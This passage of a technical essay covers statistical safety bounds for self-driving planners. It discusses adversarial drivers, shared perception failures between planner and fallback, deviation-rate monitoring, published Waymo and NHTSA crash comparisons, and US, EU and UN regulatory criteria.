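A rate measured in ordinary traffic is an average over situations, weighted by how often each arises by chance, but someone who wants to cause a crash can choose the situation. Suppose the planner fails only in a situation that arises by chance in one episode in 100 million. A log of 3 million clean episodes supports a limit of one in a million, which is correct for ordinary traffic. But a person who learns how to stage the situation can do it at any time, and the target car will then almost certainly fail. In the formula for changed traffic, w would have to be 100 million.

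The bound still holds with hostile drivers on the road if they are about as common as in the log and know nothing about the new planner. Neither condition holds for a determined attacker, who can study how the planner behaves and whose success may attract imitators. A trick that works on one car is also likely to work on every other car with the same software, whereas human drivers would each react a little differently.

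*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators on board. The Waymo car hit the back of another vehicle in only one event, which was simulated. The other driver had cut in and braked immediately, which the paper calls "consistent with antagonistic motive". One event in 6.1 million miles gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.8 per million miles. That limit applies to the traffic of the time and can't predict how often such events would happen if a group of people regularly drove this way.

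People can also block a car by standing in front of it, which doesn't show up in its collision record because the car hits nothing. They can alter a sign so that the car misreads it, and the error may affect both the planner and the fallback.

Protecting against attackers requires evidence about the worst case. A fail-safe layer like Pek and Althoff's protects against a hostile driver who stays within its assumed physical limits and traffic rules, but an attacker may well ignore the rules. Testers can also search for the planner's weak points before attackers do. The team should state that its bound excludes attacks, and it can watch for clusters of deviations at one place or around one vehicle.

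### When planner and fallback share a mistake

The planner and the fallback often receive the same perception data. If the perception software misses a pedestrian in one episode in 10 million, both policies drive on in that episode, so the log shows no deviation.

The bound survives this as long as such failures stay equally rare. The fallback would have hit the pedestrian too, so the fallback's true risk already includes the failure. A log of 3 million episodes has only a 26% chance of containing one. If the log is clean, the team won't know that the failure exists, but the resulting limit of one in a million is high enough to include it. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, Waymo's total grew by roughly 50 million miles, or about 550,000 a day. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1.1 million one-minute episodes a day, so a fleet of this size would encounter the failure about every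 nine days.

The bound fails if perception gets worse after the log ends, for example because of dirt on the sensors in the first winter, an unfamiliar type of scooter, or a new car model with differently placed cameras. It also fails if the fallback's low risk comes from a proof that assumes perfect perception, because the proof leaves out the risk from perception errors.

In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. A second planner that relied on the same classifications could easily have made the same mistake.

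One remedy is to give the fallback its own sensors and detection software. If only one of the two systems misses a pedestrian, the policies will usually choose different actions, and the log will contain a deviation. However, a false detection by either system can also cause a deviation. If each system brakes for a nonexistent obstacle in one episode in 1,000, false detections alone produce a deviation rate of about 0.2%. A team could therefore compute its bound from a fallback that shares the planner's perception and use the independent fallback as an alarm.

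### Monitoring after release

After release, the two policies can swap roles, so that the planner drives and the fallback runs in shadow mode. Until they first disagree, the car behaves the same whichever policy is driving, so the deviation rate should stay the same as before release if the assumptions hold and each whole trip counts as an episode. If the rate changes by more than chance can explain, at least one assumption has failed.

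Suppose the planner deviated in 0.4% of one-minute episodes before release, or 40 in 10,000. The team raises an alarm if it counts 60 or more deviations in a new batch of 10,000. If nothing has changed and the episodes are independent, this happens in about one batch in 500. If the rate has doubled, it happens in 99% of batches. If the team counted collisions instead, at a rate of one per million episodes, it would need 4,000 times as much driving to expect 40 of them.

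A fleet of Waymo's size would drive 10,000 one-minute episodes in about 13 minutes. These episodes would share the same weather and rush hour, so the team should compare them with episodes from the same hour in earlier weeks. It should also keep the fallback and the definition of a deviation fixed, or the rate will change for reasons unrelated to the road.

The deviation rate can rise because the road layout has changed, local drivers have formed a new habit, or a sensor affects the two policies differently. The extra deviations may all be harmless, so a rise doesn't show that the change is dangerous. A steady rate is weaker evidence, because both policies may share a perception failure, or heavier traffic may make both riskier without making them disagree. Dangerous deviations may also have replaced harmless ones. Teams therefore also need to track collisions and hard braking, especially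 after deviations. Guan and colleagues note that a learned planner that departs from expert behaviour may reach situations that were rare in its training.

Collision monitoring has to use rates, because counts rise with mileage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving all autonomous vehicles in the United States fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage grew by a factor of 3.3. The number of incidents therefore almost doubled even though the rate fell by 42%. Some of the fall in the rate may not be real, because the total mileage is an extrapolation and, as Teoh and colleagues point out, NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor incidents in June 2025.

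### What the robotaxi crash records show

Companies and safety researchers mostly rely on comparisons with human crash rates. The rates of 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles quoted earlier come from a study by Teoh and colleagues, who began with 977 incidents that operators had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual control, which left 736. They then read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

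Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison by crash type, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Waymo also updates its totals regularly. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets where the source includes them.

| Comparison | Design | Driverless miles | Result against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Police-reportable crashes in four cities, 2021–2024, without motorways | 50 million | 68% fewer crashes (60–75%); 81% fewer injury crashes (68–89%) |
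| Kusano and colleagues | Eleven crash types, to January 2025 | 56.7 million | At intersections, 96% fewer injury crashes (87–99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76–98%) |
| Waymo study reported by Awan | Matched by place, day of the week and hour | 127 million | 359 fewer injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | Human rates weighted by where its cars drive | 220.6 million | 82% fewer injury crashes; 94% fewer with serious injuries |
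| Waymo, to June 2026 | Five metropolitan areas | Over 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injuries |

These comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less than human drivers in the same cities. The mix of cities barely affects the IIHS result, since weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction from 68% to 67%. The serious-injury result to March 2026 is based on about three crashes, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact, three crashes are consistent with a reduction anywhere from 82% to 99%.

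The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues give a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there, and Waymo gives 7.25. Waymo's rate includes an estimate of crashes unreported to police, but the same adjustment would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues' IIHS study includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The reduction in injury crashes is 76% against Teoh and colleagues' benchmark and 90% against Waymo's.

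Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since nobody inside can get hurt. About half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an unoccupied car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect for all US operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66% of comparable human ones. When only crashes with occupied driverless cars are counted, the driverless share rises to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but a passenger can't use it to judge how well the car drives.

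The same study warns against counting every towed car as evidence of a serious crash. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 of the crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed. Companies collect a car that can't resume driving even if the damage is slight. The study also found that operators' descriptions can mislead. Contact points indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model given only the descriptions classified it that way in just seven of those.

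Crash rates from small samples can also be misleading. Waymo's cars had two police-reportable crashes in their first 555,000 driverless miles in Austin, a rate 3% above that of human drivers. By March 2026, after 15.8 million miles there, their rate of injury crashes was 79% below Waymo's benchmark. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

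A crash record can supply the fallback's risk in a deviation bound. Suppose the fallback is an old release that accounts for all of Waymo's 64 crashes in 50 million miles, and a team wants 95% confidence that an update crashes less often than human drivers. If the allowed error is split equally between the old release's crash count and the update's deviation count, the upper limit on the old release's crash rate is 1.64 per million miles, which is 2.42 below the human rate of 4.06. At half a mile per episode, the update may therefore deviate in at most one episode in about 830,000. Showing this would take about 3 million episodes without a deviation, or 1.5 million miles, which a fleet of Waymo's size covers in under three days.

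Mileage is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a large fleet. The update must also change the car's behaviour less than once in 13,000 hours of driving, which is harder to achieve. The 50 million miles came from several releases, so a real calculation would need a record for the release used as the fallback.

### What regulators ask for

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. An opinion piece on Streetsblog reports that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Later that month, the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal standards. The piece argues that manufacturers should have to show what their cars do when ordinary traffic rules don't apply, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

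NHTSA requires operators to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring operators to report mileage by month, location and type of operation. To check a deviation bound, a regulator would also need to know which release served as the fallback, how many episodes the company logged and how many candidate planners it tried on them.

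The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The regulation doesn't require a deviation bound, but manufacturers could offer one as supporting evidence. Showing 10⁻⁷ per hour directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles an hour, which is more than three times Waymo's total mileage.

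UN Regulation No. 157, a 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping, includes a model of a competent and careful human driver. The model indicates which collisions such a driver could avoid in specified situations, such as a car cutting in. Like a deviation count, this compares the system with a reference driver, but only in those situations, and it doesn't give the probability of a collision in ordinary traffic.
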